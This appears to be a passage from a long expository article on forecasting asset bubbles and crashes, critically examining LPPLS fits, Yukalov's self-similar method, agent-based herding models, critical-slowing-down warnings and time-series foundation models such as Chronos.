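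This is a much better design than fitting old crashes, but the results are hard to score. Gold, one of the first four assets, peaked in early December 2009 and lost about 13 percent by February, which looks like the end of a bubble. But by May it had reached a new record, and it kept rising until 2011. Lin and Sornette say that a bubble can end with or without a crash, and that the model doesn't specify what comes next. By that definition, a forecast can count as a success even if the price only pauses, though somebody who wanted a crash warning wouldn't consider it one.

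The group's clearest success came in 2015, when it diagnosed a bubble in Chinese shares in its monthly report of 10 June. The Shanghai index peaked on 12 June and lost about a third of its value in less than four weeks.

A warning two days before the peak is impressive and can't be dismissed as hindsight. But the same reports cover hundreds of shares and indexes. To judge the method, we need to know how many other assets looked equally dangerous that month and how many of those then crashed. The group's research on past bubbles can't settle this because earlier publications had already identified all forty cases in the volatility study as bubbles that ended in crashes, which leaves no false alarms in the sample.

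### Why the critical time is hard to estimate

October 1987 is the standard example of a crash that LPPLS fits. Three studies used daily S&P 500 data from 1980 to 1986, with slight differences in how they applied the model, and got quite different critical times:

| Source | Trading days after the end of 1986 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Grobys (2025) | 109 | Early June 1987 |
| Sornette's book | 158 | Mid-August 1987 |
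| Earlier study by Grobys | 294 | Start of March 1988 |
| Actual crash | 202 | 19 October 1987 |

Sornette's estimate looks better if the target is the end of the bubble rather than the crash, because the S&P 500 peaked on 25 August. But the estimates span nine months. On the morning of the crash, an investor who trusted the last of them would have expected another four months of gains.

David Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano explained this spread in 2013. They called the critical time a "sloppy" parameter, meaning that it can change a lot while the curve fits almost as well, because the other parameters adjust to compensate.

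Grobys's fits to monthly S&P 500 prices from 1871 to 2022 gave widely different critical times. The search ran from 500 random starting points and found an acceptable solution from 263. At least half of these solutions fitted the data almost as well as the best one, with squared errors within about 0.1 percent of the minimum. But the critical times ranged from 29 months after the end of the data to 152 years after it, the limit of the search, with a median of about 95 years.

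The 1987 estimates suggest that the problem remains even with data from a single boom of a few years, which should give a clearer answer than 150 years of data that include many booms and crashes.

Brée and Nathan Joseph raised a different objection, also in 2013. They fitted the model to 11 crashes of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven fits had parameters within the limits that Johansen and Sornette had proposed, and those limits came from fits to earlier crashes. London's 2020 crash lacked the pattern, and Song and colleagues called it external. Labelling such crashes external keeps them from counting against the model, although an investor loses the same amount whatever the label.

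### The same pattern in shuffled returns

Many studies decide whether an LPPLS fit is real by testing whether its residuals, the gaps between the price and the fitted curve, are stationary. If the price keeps returning to the curve, they conclude that it was following the pattern. They usually use the left-tailed Dickey-Fuller test, with critical values from standard tables.

Grobys, a finance researcher at the University of Vaasa, tested this procedure on artificial prices that couldn't contain the pattern. Each series used actual S&P 500 returns, drawn at random with replacement. This kept the usual size of the returns, including the extreme ones, but destroyed any pattern in their order. Grobys then fitted the LPPLS curve to 1,000 such series and tested the residuals of each.

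| Data | False positives at the 1 percent level | Statistic for the real prices | Corrected 5 percent critical value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, monthly, 1871–2022 | 84.8% | −3.23 | −4.68 | 0.60 |
| S&P 500, daily, 1980–1986 | 82.8% | −2.62 | −4.69 | 0.81 |
| Gold futures, daily, 2015–2024 | 81.0% | −4.62 | −4.66 | 0.06 |

A test at the 1 percent level should give a false positive for one series in a hundred, but this one gave more than 80. The standard critical value of −2.57 is meant for a series with no curve fitted to it. A curve with seven adjustable parameters can follow a random walk quite closely, so the residuals keep crossing zero even when the fitted pattern is meaningless. Grobys got much the same result from a version that kept short runs of returns together to preserve some of the volatility clustering.

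With corrected critical values, the years before the 1987 crash look ordinary. About 81 percent of the artificial series gave stronger evidence of the pattern than the real prices did. Gold came closest to a significant result. Its fitted curve had a critical time around 20 December 2024, but gold didn't crash and rose by more than half in 2025.

A right-tailed test for explosive growth did better but still gave too many false positives. On the artificial S&P 500 series, its false positive rate was 13 percent with monthly data and 8.7 percent with daily data, against the same nominal rate of 1 percent.

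These results seem to contradict a 2014 study by Li Lin, Ruo En Ren and Sornette, which reported false positives in only about 0.2 percent of artificial series. Those series came from a GARCH model, which Grobys argues imitates real markets poorly. How the two studies handled the parameter limits probably matters at least as much. Lin and colleagues fitted the curve first and counted only the fits whose parameters fell inside the limits. Grobys forced every fit to stay inside them, and many ended up exactly at a limit, where a careful user would discard them. At least a tenth of the monthly fits had $\omega$ at its minimum of 5, and at least a tenth had $\beta$ at its maximum of 0.9.

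So the 80 percent figure applies to one common way of using the model, and Grobys doesn't claim to have refuted the model itself. The corrected test may also be too weak to detect a short boom at the end of a seven-year sample. But a test that can't detect the boom before 1987 wouldn't have warned anyone of the crash.

### Yukalov's alternative to autoregression

LPPLS assumes the same kind of curve for every bubble. Yukalov prefers to let each market's own data determine the curve. The method needs very few data points. Gluzman and Yukalov demonstrated it in 1998 on three quarterly averages of Swiss industrial share prices from 1987: 206.9, 211.5 and 245.5. It works as follows:

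1. Average the prices within each period. The Swiss figures are already averages.
2. Number the quarters 0, 1 and 2, and pass a polynomial $a_0 + a_1 t + a_2 t^2$ exactly through the points. Here it is $206.9 - 10.1\,t + 14.7\,t^2$.
3. Use the same coefficients in a nested exponential, which has one exponential, here called $g$, inside another:

$$F(t) = a_0\, e^{a_1 t g / a_0}, \qquad g = e^{a_2 \tau t / a_1}$$

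4. Choose the last parameter, $\tau$, so that this curve and the simpler one without the inner exponential give the same forecast. This "fixed-point condition" is

$$\tau = \exp\left(\frac{a_2}{a_1}\, \tau t\right)$$

For the fourth quarter, $t = 3$ and the condition becomes $\tau = e^{-4.37\tau}$, which gives $\tau = 0.286$. Because the inner exponential now equals $\tau$, the forecast is simply

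$$a_0 \exp\left(\frac{a_1}{a_0}\, \tau t\right) = 206.9 \times e^{-0.0419} = 198.4$$

The actual value was 202.5. The method had forecast a crash from three rising numbers, and its forecast was only 2 percent too low. The polynomial alone would have given 308.9. An AR(1) with a positive coefficient could have produced this forecast only with a long-run mean far below the latest price.

But a much simpler rule does just as well here. Assuming that the index would fall back to its first-quarter level gives a forecast of 206.9, which is 2.2 percent too high.

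### When three rising prices imply a crash

The Swiss forecast depends on the sign of $a_1$, the slope of the polynomial at the first point. Let $X$ be the first rise, here 4.6, and $Y$ the second, here 34. Then

$$a_1 = \frac{3X - Y}{2}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{Y - X}{2}$$

If the second rise is more than three times the first, $a_1$ is negative. Since $\tau$ is always positive, the exponent in the forecast is negative too. The method then forecasts that the next value will fall below the first of the three, regardless of the market or what is driving it.

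The negative slope comes from drawing a parabola through the points. A parabola that rises gently and then steeply may have to dip slightly at the start. The Swiss figures don't show that shares were falling in early 1987, but the forecast extends this imaginary decline into the fourth quarter.

Accelerations this large are common. If successive changes were independent and normally distributed around zero, the second of two rises would be more than three times the first about one time in five. Someone checking many markets would therefore regularly get crash forecasts by chance.

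Smaller accelerations can also produce a forecast of a fall. If $Y$ is more than about 1.22 times $X$ but less than three times $X$, the equation for $\tau$ has no solution. Gluzman and Yukalov then set $\tau$ to zero, so the forecast is $a_0 \exp(a_1 t/a_0)$. When the moves are small compared with the price, this forecast is below the latest price whenever the second rise is more than about 1.4 times the first. If price changes were random, that would happen after about two in five pairs of rises.

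The forecast can jump when the method switches between the two cases. For the values 100, 110 and 122.18, the smallest solution for $\tau$ is 2.54 and the forecast is 197. If the last value is 122.19 instead, there is no solution and the forecast is 131. Gluzman and Yukalov object to nonlinear equations because a negligible extra term can drastically change how they behave, but their own method can have the same weakness.

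### The Nasdaq at the end of 1998

The dot-com boom is a good test because the price accelerated for a year before the boom's last and largest stage. The Nasdaq closed 1996 at about 1,291, 1997 at 1,570 and 1998 at 2,193. The two rises are 279 and 622, so the second is 2.2 times the first. The equation for $\tau$ has no solution, and the forecast for the end of 1999 is

$$1291 \times \exp\left(\frac{3 \times 107.8}{1291}\right) \approx 1660$$

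That is a fall of 24 percent. Instead, the index rose by 86 percent, to 4,069. Someone who acted on the forecast would have sold before the best year in the index's history. The index did not fall below 1,660 until 2001.

Yukalov recommends averaging the data first, so year-end closes may be an unfair test. The Nasdaq's average level was about 1,165 in 1996, 1,469 in 1997 and 1,795 in 1998. The two yearly rises are nearly equal, and the equation for $\tau$ has a solution, 1.13. This gives a forecast of about 2,740 for 1999, and the actual average was about 2,730.

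This forecast is remarkably accurate, but it comes from the same market over the same three years as the forecast of a 24 percent fall. The strong rally in late 1998 largely determines the year-end figure but has much less effect on the average. A forecaster at the time would have had to choose between predicting a crash and predicting a rise of about 50 percent, without knowing which would be right.

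The accurate forecast also depends on solving the equation for $\tau$. Gluzman and Yukalov handled a very similar case differently. For Malaysian output from 1987 to 1989, the equation has a solution near 1.11, but they set $\tau$ to zero, which, under their rules, they should do only when the equation has no solution. Their forecast was 107.1, and the actual value was 107.4. Using the solution would have given 110.3. If we set $\tau$ to zero for the Nasdaq averages too, the forecast drops from 2,740 to 2,480.

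Yukalov later changed the method itself. Yukalov's 2001 paper counts time backwards from the latest observation, which makes the latest price the starting point of the forecast. It also replaces the fixed-point condition with a formula that always has a solution. The 2023 review goes back to the fixed-point condition but calculates the inner coefficient differently. Applying each version to the same three numbers gives:

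| Version | Swiss shares, fourth quarter of 1987 | Nasdaq, end of 1999 | Nasdaq, 1999 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, with $\tau$ handled as for Malaysia | 198 | 1,660 | 2,480 |
| 2001 | 306 | 3,130 | 2,160 |
| 2023 | 198 | No solution | 2,140 |
| No change from the latest value | 246 | 2,193 | 1,795 |
| Actual | 203 | 4,069 | 2,730 |

The 2001 version forecasts a boom for Swiss shares in 1987, when they in fact crashed. With time running backwards, $a_1$ is the slope at the latest point, which is always positive for an accelerating rise, so the method forecasts a further rise. For the Nasdaq in 1999, that was the right direction.

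Yukalov admits in the 2023 review that different booms and crashes may need different conditions for $\tau$. If so, the forecaster has to know which kind of boom is under way, and the paper gives no rule for telling the kinds apart in advance.

### How the published examples were chosen

Gluzman and Yukalov's 1998 paper presents 19 examples, mostly with errors below 5 percent. They say they examined hundreds of cases and the forecasts were reasonable in the majority. They don't say how they chose the 19, how large the majority was, or what happened in the remaining cases. Those remaining cases matter most for crash warnings, because they would include the accelerating prices that kept rising.

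Yukalov and Gluzman are more open about their selection in the 1999 paper. They deliberately chose bubbles that burst because they considered these the hardest to describe. This is a sensible test of whether the method can produce a crash, but it can't show how often the method forecasts a crash that never comes.

This later paper uses six data points and combines several forecasts into a weighted average, with a standard deviation to show how much they disagree. For British copper prices, Danish shares and world commodity prices, the standard deviation is between 50 and 68 percent of the forecast, but the actual errors are only 4, 5 and 10 percent. If the standard deviations were realistic and the errors normally distributed, three errors this small would occur together about once in 2,300 attempts. Either the standard deviation is a poor guide to the size of the error, or the examples are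 unusually favourable.

The method also needs a rule for choosing among competing forecasts. In 1998, Gluzman and Yukalov calculated a "multiplier" for each forecast, which measures how much it changes when the simplest forecast changes. They considered a forecast stable if its multiplier was between −1 and 1, and considered the forecast with the multiplier closest to zero the best.

In several of their examples, the rule picks the less accurate forecast:

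| Example | Forecast the rule prefers | Alternative | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine shares, third quarter of 1987 | 405.4 | 421.8 | 424.5 |
| Korean shares, 1992 | 389.1 | 413.5 | 422.6 |
| US imports, 1976 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 60.8 |

The paper openly reports both its preferred forecast and the alternative each time, and the differences are small. But it describes both Philippine forecasts as close to the actual value and calls the alternative for US imports "also good", which gives the method two chances to be right. The method would look less accurate if judged on the preferred forecasts alone.

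One of the most accurate forecasts was probably lucky. Yemen's output fell from 1,084 to 826 between 1979 and 1981. For 1982, one version of the curve gives 1,006 and the other gives almost zero. Gluzman and Yukalov average the two and get 503, and the actual figure was 502. There is no obvious reason why an economy's output should be halfway between a recovery and zero.

### Four forecasts for March 1998

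The method has had at least one real test. In *Fixed Points in Self–Similar Analysis of Time Series*, written in early March 1998, Gluzman and Yukalov forecast where four American share indexes would be at the end of that month. They first checked the method on February and came within about 1 percent for the S&P 500 and the New York Stock Exchange's index. For March, they forecast falls in all four.

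| Index | End of February 1998 | Forecast for the end of March | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1,049 | 915 | 1,102 |
| Dow Jones | 8,546 | 7,442 | 8,800 |
| Nasdaq | 1,771 | 1,570 | 1,836 |

All three of these indexes rose, and the forecasts were too low by 14 to 17 percent. Choosing a different candidate forecast wouldn't have corrected the error. For the S&P 500, the eight candidates ranged from 862 to 986, all well below the February close.

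American share indexes usually move together, so this is closer to one failed forecast than to several, and one failure doesn't prove the method is useless. Still, a forecast of no change would have missed by only 3 to 5 percent, and an autoregression fitted to monthly returns would have forecast something close to no change.

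## Model traders who imitate one another

The curves in the last section describe the shape of a boom but not the behaviour behind it. In another group of models, traders follow rules for making forecasts or copying one another, and prices result from what they do. The survey *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) traces this approach back to 1974. The basic version has two kinds of trader: chartists, who follow price trends, and fundamentalists, who buy and sell according to what they think an asset is worth.

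### Herding in one equation

Yukalov, Sornette and Yukalova, in *Nonlinear Dynamical Model of Regime Switching Between Conventions and Business Cycles*, don't simulate individual traders. They write two equations for the market as a whole:

$$dx = y\,dt + \sigma\,dW, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha x + \beta y + A x^3 e^{-x^2/\mu^2} + B y^3 e^{-y^2/\lambda^2}$$

As before, $x$ is the logarithmic mispricing, $\log(p/p^*)$, and $y$ is its drift, or how fast it is changing. In the first equation, the mispricing moves with its drift and with random shocks of size $\sigma$. In the second, traders change the drift instead of the price, which allows for a delay between their decisions and their effect on prices.

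| Term | What it represents | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha x$ | Individual response to mispricing | Corrects it if $\alpha$ is negative, adds to it if $\alpha$ is positive |
| $\beta y$ | Friction, such as commissions and taxes | Slows every movement, since $\beta$ is negative |
| $A x^3 e^{-x^2/\mu^2}$ | Collective response to a large mispricing | Herding if $A$ is positive. A larger $\mu$, meaning more uncertainty about fundamental value, lets it go further |
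| $B y^3 e^{-y^2/\lambda^2}$ | Collective response to a fast trend | Trend-following if $B$ is positive. A larger $\lambda$, meaning looser regulation, lets it act on faster trends |

The cubic terms make herding negligible when the mispricing is small and powerful when it is large. In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha = \beta = -1$, $A = B = 1$, $\mu = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. When the drift is zero, the second equation gives a force of −0.38 at $x = 0.5$, so the market corrects itself. At $x = 2$ the force is +0.94, and herding drives the price further up. At $x = 4$ it is −2.83, so herding no longer outweighs the correction and the price is pushed back down.

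The market therefore has three resting points, one at fundamental value and the others at $x = 2.93$ and $x = -2.93$, where the correcting and herding terms balance. A tipping point lies between fundamental value and the upper resting point, at about $x = 1.2$. Yukalov and colleagues call the outer resting points "conventions", prices that persist because investors share a belief in them. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics*, criticise economists for assuming that a market has only one equilibrium and reaches it immediately.

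Without noise, the market stays at whichever resting point it reaches, but noise can produce a run of bad shocks that pushes an overpriced market below the tipping point, and the price then collapses to fundamental value. In simulations that start on the overpriced side, Yukalov and colleagues find that the price stays near the upper resting point with $\sigma = 0.2$, eventually drops to fundamental value with $\sigma = 1$, and jumps among all three resting points with $\sigma = 3$. The jumps come at random times, so the model gives the odds of a crash but not its date. Yukalov and colleagues suggest that the model could explain why regime-switching statistics describe markets well.

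Looser regulation can also produce cycles. With $\lambda = 1$, friction is stronger than trend-following at every speed. With $\lambda = 2$, trend-following is stronger when the drift is between about 1.2 and 2.9, and the market can then swing around all three resting points indefinitely. Yukalov and colleagues list 21 types of market altogether.

This model supports Yukalov's case against linear forecasting. An autoregression fitted to prices near fundamental value would forecast a return to that value from any price, but above the tipping point the market moves away from it. A nonlinear equation fitted to the same calm data would hardly do better, because ordinary noise would hide the herding term. At $x = 0.1$, a price about 10 percent too high, that term is only 1 percent as large as the correcting term.

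The numbers are also far from realistic. At a mispricing of 2.93, the price is 19 times fundamental value and would have to fall 95 percent to return to it. Yukalov and colleagues left calibration to later work, and Yukalov's 2023 review presents the equation again without estimates for any market.

### Two rules and a crash in period 18

William Brock and Cars Hommes published a model in 1998 in which traders choose between forecasting rules according to recent profits. *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models using Neural Networks* (2019) gives a common version:

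$$d_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+r}\sum_h n_{h,t+1}\,(g_h d_t + b_h) + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad n_{h,t+1} = \frac{e^{\theta U_{h,t}}}{\sum_k e^{\theta U_{k,t}}}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the price and fundamental value, $r$ is the interest rate, and $n_h$ is the share of traders who use rule $h$. Each rule has a trend coefficient $g_h$ and a bias $b_h$. $U_h$ is the rule's latest profit, and a larger $\theta$ means traders switch faster to the rule that has just earned the most.

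A fundamentalist has $g = b = 0$ and expects the gap to close. A trend follower has a positive $g$. *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates* (2017) calls the trend follower "strong" if $g$ exceeds $1 + r$. Without a bias, the trend rule is an autoregression with one coefficient.

Suppose a share pays a dividend of 1 each period and the interest rate is 10 percent, so the share is worth 10. Trend followers use $g = 1.2$. Fundamentalists pay 1 a period for research, and $\theta = 4$. Each trader buys one share for every unit of profit expected beyond the interest. The price is 10 until a rumour lifts it to 11 in period 0, and there are no shocks after that.

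| Period | Share of traders following the trend | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 11.40 |
| 10 | 97% | 11.89 |
| 14 | 95% | 12.27 |
| 15 | 93% | 12.29 |
| 16 | 86% | 12.16 |
| 17 | 52% | 11.22 |
| 18 | 0% | 10.00 |

At first almost everyone follows the trend, because research costs money and the mispricing is small. The mispricing would have to grow by 10 percent a period to match the interest rate, but it never grows by more than about 7 percent, so trend followers lose a little each period. Their losses increase roughly with the square of the mispricing, and by period 16 they almost equal the cost of research. Half the traders then switch to research, which brings the price down and causes much larger losses for the remaining trend followers, who switch too.

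No news arrives in period 16. *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (Hommes, 2013) describes bubbles of this kind, which begin with a shock to fundamentals and grow as traders switch rules.

An analyst who knew the fundamental value and fitted an AR(1) to the gap up to period 12 would get a coefficient of 1.06 and forecast a price of 13.0 for period 18, but the actual price is 10.0. Nonlinearity does cause the error here, because someone who knew the switching rule and its parameters could have forecast the crash exactly.

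### Bubbles in the laboratory

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, tested whether people behave anything like this. Groups of six participants forecast a share price for 50 periods and earned more money the more accurate they were. They didn't trade. A computer worked out the demand that their forecasts implied and set the price:

$$p_t = \frac{\text{average forecast for } t+1 \;+\; 3}{1.05}$$

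Participants knew the dividend, which averaged 3, and the interest rate of 5 percent, so they could calculate the fundamental value of 60. They didn't know the pricing equation and couldn't see one another's forecasts. The price was 60 if everyone forecast 60, but it was 98 if everyone forecast 100, so a shared forecast could be far above the fundamental value and still be close to the price.

Large bubbles formed in five of the six markets, and prices reached as much as 15 times fundamental value. Prices crashed only after forecasts reached 1,000, the highest number the software accepted.

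In a group of six, one or two people might sway the rest. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, repeated the experiment with 21 to 32 people in each market. Large bubbles formed in six of seven markets, faster and more often than in the small groups. If individual errors were independent, they should have cancelled out better in the larger groups. Most participants forecast badly and earned very little.

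Simple linear rules described the forecasts of many participants. One common type was trend-following:

$$\text{forecast for } t+1 = p_{t-1} + \gamma\,(p_{t-1} - p_{t-2})$$

This is an autoregressive rule with two lags. It starts from $p_{t-1}$ because participants had to forecast the next price before they knew the current one. Another rule starts from a mixture of the last price and a longer-run anchor and adds the last price change.

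People who use such rules can create a crash that the rules fail to foresee. Suppose everyone uses the trend rule with $\gamma = 1.3$, and the ceiling on forecasts has held the price at 955 for two periods. The trend is now zero, so everyone forecasts 955. But a forecast of 955 produces a price of only 913, which looks like a downward trend, and the fall feeds on itself:

| Periods after the price stalls | Forecast for this period | Actual price |
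|---|---|---|
| 2 | 955 | 819 |
| 3 | 857 | 667 |
| 4 | 698 | 451 |
| 5 | 470 | 163 |

The forecasts cause the fall and are still too high every time, because the rule ignores its own effect on the price.

This example is linear except for the ceiling. Putting the trend rule into the pricing equation gives $p_t = 2.19\,p_{t-1} - 1.24\,p_{t-2} + 2.86$, an AR(2) with a cycle of about 35 periods and swings that grow by 11 percent a period. An outsider who fitted an AR(2) to the prices could forecast the market's turning points better than the traders in it. Real traders are harder to forecast because they use different rules and switch between them.

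Generalising from these markets to real ones is risky. A formula set the price, a computer did all the trading, and participants could lose only their earnings from the experiment. The results also depended on the design. An earlier version, with computerised fundamental traders and a price limit of 100, produced no large bubbles. Prices quickly settled at fundamental value in a market where high forecasts lowered the price, as happens when farmers expect high prices and plant more. But professionals follow trends too. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds held technology stocks during the bubble and sold before the crash.

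### What the models forecast

These models show how a crash can happen without news, but that doesn't mean they can forecast one. Bao and colleagues reproduced the typical laboratory pattern over 50 periods with a model in which people switch among simple rules. *Structural Estimation of Behavioral Heterogeneity* (2018) found that a model with both fundamentalists and chartists matched the S&P 500 much better than a model with only one type. Both results concern only how well a model describes prices.

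The best evidence that agent-based models can forecast comes from the wider economy. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published a model of Austria with millions of simulated households and firms. In periods not used to fit the model, its forecasts of variables such as output and inflation were competitive with those from VARs and from standard macroeconomic models, in which households and firms plan ahead. However, the comparison did not cover market crashes. The simulated households and firms also use AR(1) equations to form their expectations, so the model still relies partly on autoregression.

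### Similar prices, different crash dates

An analyst calibrates an agent-based model by simulating prices with a set of parameters, comparing them with real prices and adjusting the parameters. The comparison usually covers general features of the data, such as how often large moves occur and whether they cluster. Many parameter sets can match these features about equally well.

In the two-rule market, different parameters can produce nearly the same early prices but crashes at different times. Suppose that traders switch half as fast, with $\theta = 2$ instead of 4, and that research costs 2 a period instead of 1. The price is still 11.40 in period 5, and in period 10 it is 11.95 instead of 11.89. With any realistic amount of noise, nobody could tell the two markets apart by then. But the second bubble peaks in period 20 instead of 15, at 13.24, and its collapse ends in period 23 instead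 of 18. A forecaster could distinguish the two parameter sets only once the crash came, which is too late to warn of it.

Better software helps only with the search for parameter values. *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates* trains a fast approximation of a slow simulation, so that an analyst can try far more values. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) combines such approximations with search methods that imitate evolution and swarms. Neither approach adds information to the price history, so if that history fits several crash dates, the analyst still can't tell which is right.

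Data on traders' positions or forecasts would narrow the choice. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* notes that some of these models take the fundamental value as given. That is reasonable for studying how traders affect one another, but a forecaster has to estimate the fundamental value, which is the hardest number to estimate.

### Warning signs near a tipping point

The theory may be usable without estimating a full model. As a system approaches a tipping point, the forces that pull it back after a disturbance get weaker, so it recovers more slowly. Scientists call this critical slowing down and have looked for it in lakes, ecosystems and the climate.

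The coefficient $\phi$ in an AR(1) model measures how slowly a series recovers from a disturbance. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) shows that $\phi$ equals the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the one before, and that it approaches one near a tipping point. With $\phi = 0.5$, half of a disturbance is gone after one period. Losing half takes almost 7 periods with $\phi = 0.9$ and 34 with $\phi = 0.98$. The variance also rises, because new shocks arrive before old ones have faded.

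If markets behaved this way, an analyst could treat a rising coefficient in an autoregression as a warning of a crash, even though the model couldn't forecast the crash itself.

Share prices make this difficult because they already resemble a random walk, with a coefficient near one, while returns have an autocorrelation near zero. Researchers therefore subtract a moving average from the log price and study what is left. But the length of the average strongly affects the result. For a pure random walk minus its average over the last $w$ days, the lag-one autocorrelation is $1 - 3/(2w-1)$. That is 0.92 for a 20-day average and 0.98 for a 100-day one, even though a random walk has no tipping point. So only a rise in autocorrelation over time, measured with the same window throughout, could be a warning.

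### Tests on past crashes

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) looked for such a rise in three American indexes, one German and one British. The autocorrelation had little or no upward trend before the Dow Jones crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and the results for the other indexes were similar.

The variance did rise before these crashes. In 115 years of Dow data, two measures of variability rose strongly during 16 periods. Five of these came before the four major crashes, four came before lesser crises, and seven were false alarms. Even this count is generous, because it includes a 1983 crisis in Israel as a success, and there is little reason to expect American share prices to signal a crisis there. The timing also varied widely. The signal before the dot-com crash began in December 1995,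 more than four years early. Five of the seven false alarms came between 1945 and 1970.

Guttal and colleagues think markets jump because the shocks get bigger, not because a tipping point gets closer. They simulated a system with two stable states and gradually increased the noise. Before the system jumped from one state to the other, its variance rose but its autocorrelation didn't. The same thing could happen in Yukalov's model, where stronger noise makes jumps between resting points more frequent. If so, herding could cause crashes without critical slowing down.

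In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) looked for critical slowing down in the S&P 500 before the 1987 and 2008 crashes, Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1997 Asian crisis, and the Nasdaq before the 2000 crash. They found statistical evidence of it before October 1987, but mixed or insignificant results for the later crises.

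Both teams studied how the S&P 500 behaved in 1987, and they reached different conclusions. Diks and colleagues note that the two teams used different settings, such as how much data to include. A warning that depends on such choices isn't much use to someone who has to make them before the crash.

*Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* reports a more hopeful result. It maps how European stock markets influence one another and reports that these links switch rapidly on and off before major shifts. Tracking the links could detect something a single index misses, but the evidence begins with a visual inspection of past shifts, which makes it easy to find patterns in hindsight.

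### Seven Bitcoin crashes

The newest test uses cryptocurrency markets, where traders borrow heavily and exchanges publish data on their positions every few minutes. When prices fall far enough, exchanges automatically close positions that can no longer cover their losses, which can start a cascade of forced sales like those of leveraged funds. On 10 October 2025, such a cascade closed more than $19 billion of positions within hours.

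*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) studied seven Bitcoin cascades, repeating the analysis with 39 combinations of settings. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which the autocorrelation rose significantly before the cascade, for the price and for open interest (the total value of outstanding contracts).

| Cascade | Price | Open interest |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 67% | 38% |
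| November 2022 | 67% | 54% |
| August 2024 | 72% | 8% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% |
| February 2025 | 3% | 10% |
| April 2025 | 85% | 21% |
| October 2025 | 10% | 59% |

Garcia Seuma first studied the October 2025 cascade, which suggested that the warning appears in borrowing and order data but not in prices. The August 2024 cascade showed the reverse. Across all seven cascades, the price signal was missing only in February and October 2025, when unexpected tariff announcements hit the market. The April 2025 cascade also involved tariffs, but traders knew the announcement date in advance. Garcia Seuma suggests that slowing down appears only when stress builds over hours or days, and rightly calls this a hypothesis, since only two cascades lacked the signal.

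The result of five out of seven is weaker than it sounds. In August 2024, the typical rise in the price's autocorrelation had a Kendall's tau of 0.05. Kendall's tau, a measure of trend, is 1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one and 0 if there is no trend. A tau of 0.05 means that the later value was higher in only 52.5 percent of pairs. With thousands of overlapping measurements, even a trend this weak can pass a standard significance test.

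Garcia Seuma did compare one other signal, the variability of the balance between aggressive buying and selling, with 300 ordinary periods that no crash followed. This variability fell before all six cascades with available data, as if traders were settling on one side. Taken together, the six falls were very unlikely to be due to chance, but two of them looked no different from ordinary periods. Even this signal, which comes from orders and not prices, is therefore too weak to warn of a particular crash.

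## Try a neural network trained on many series

Rising autocorrelation and variance are warning signs that researchers chose in advance. A neural network can instead learn whatever patterns in a large collection of series improve its forecasts. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 general-purpose networks of this kind, called time-series foundation models. The same network can forecast electricity demand, road traffic or share prices without being fitted to each one separately.

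Many of these networks are still autoregressive in a wider sense. They forecast the next value from earlier ones, add the forecast to the history and repeat. Most of them are transformers, the type of network also used in chatbots. An AR(p) model applies the same $p$ weights to every history, while a transformer computes new weights from the values in each history. A 5 percent rise after a calm year can therefore lead to a different forecast than the same rise after a volatile one.

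### From returns to tokens

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, describe two widely used models, Chronos from Amazon and TimesFM from Google. Chronos treats numbers much as a language model treats words:

1. Divide every past value by the average size of the values in the history. If daily returns average 0.8 percent in size, a fall of 2 percent becomes −2.5.
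2. Sort the results into about 4,000 narrow bins, and replace each one with the number of its bin, called a token.
3. Calculate a probability for every possible next token.
4. Draw one token at random using those probabilities, add it to the history, and continue to the end of the forecast period.
5. Convert the tokens back into returns. Repeating the draws gives many possible paths, and so a range of outcomes.

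Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the token that came next. To forecast a new series, the user supplies its recent history without changing the weights, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

TimesFM reads the history in blocks of, typically, 32 values and outputs numbers directly instead of using bins. Because its training minimises squared errors, it could learn only the mean forecast for the Blanchard and Watson bubble. Chronos could in principle give a much more useful forecast, showing a 95 percent chance of growth and a 5 percent chance of collapse.

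But the forecaster has to look at the whole range of outcomes. Rahimikia and colleagues averaged 20 draws from Chronos to get a single forecast. If each draw has a 5 percent chance of containing a collapse, none of the 20 will contain one about 36 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, that rises to 98 percent.

Chronos also can't forecast values more than 15 times the average size of its inputs, because its default bins stop there. If daily returns average 0.8 percent in size, the largest fall it can forecast is 12 percent, so it could not have forecast the 20.5 percent fall of 19 October 1987, however well it was trained. Feeding it prices instead of returns removes that problem, but each bin is then about 0.7 percent of the price wide, nearly as large as a typical daily move.

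### Linearity goes, but the future must still look familiar

Yukalov's objection to linearity doesn't apply to these networks, which are nonlinear. It's less clear whether the objection to constant parameters applies. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network takes recent history as input, so its forecasts can still adapt to a structural break. Once a series has moved to a new level, the network can forecast from that level, much as the no-change rule does.

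The network needs the new conditions to resemble something in its training data, and training on many series could help with this. An autoregression fitted to New York share prices contains no information about the Tokyo boom of the 1980s, while a network trained on both markets might apply what it learned from one to the other. However, most general-purpose models are trained on very little financial data. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Kronos* that such data make up 0.45 percent of the training data for Chronos and less than 0.01 percent for TimesFM.

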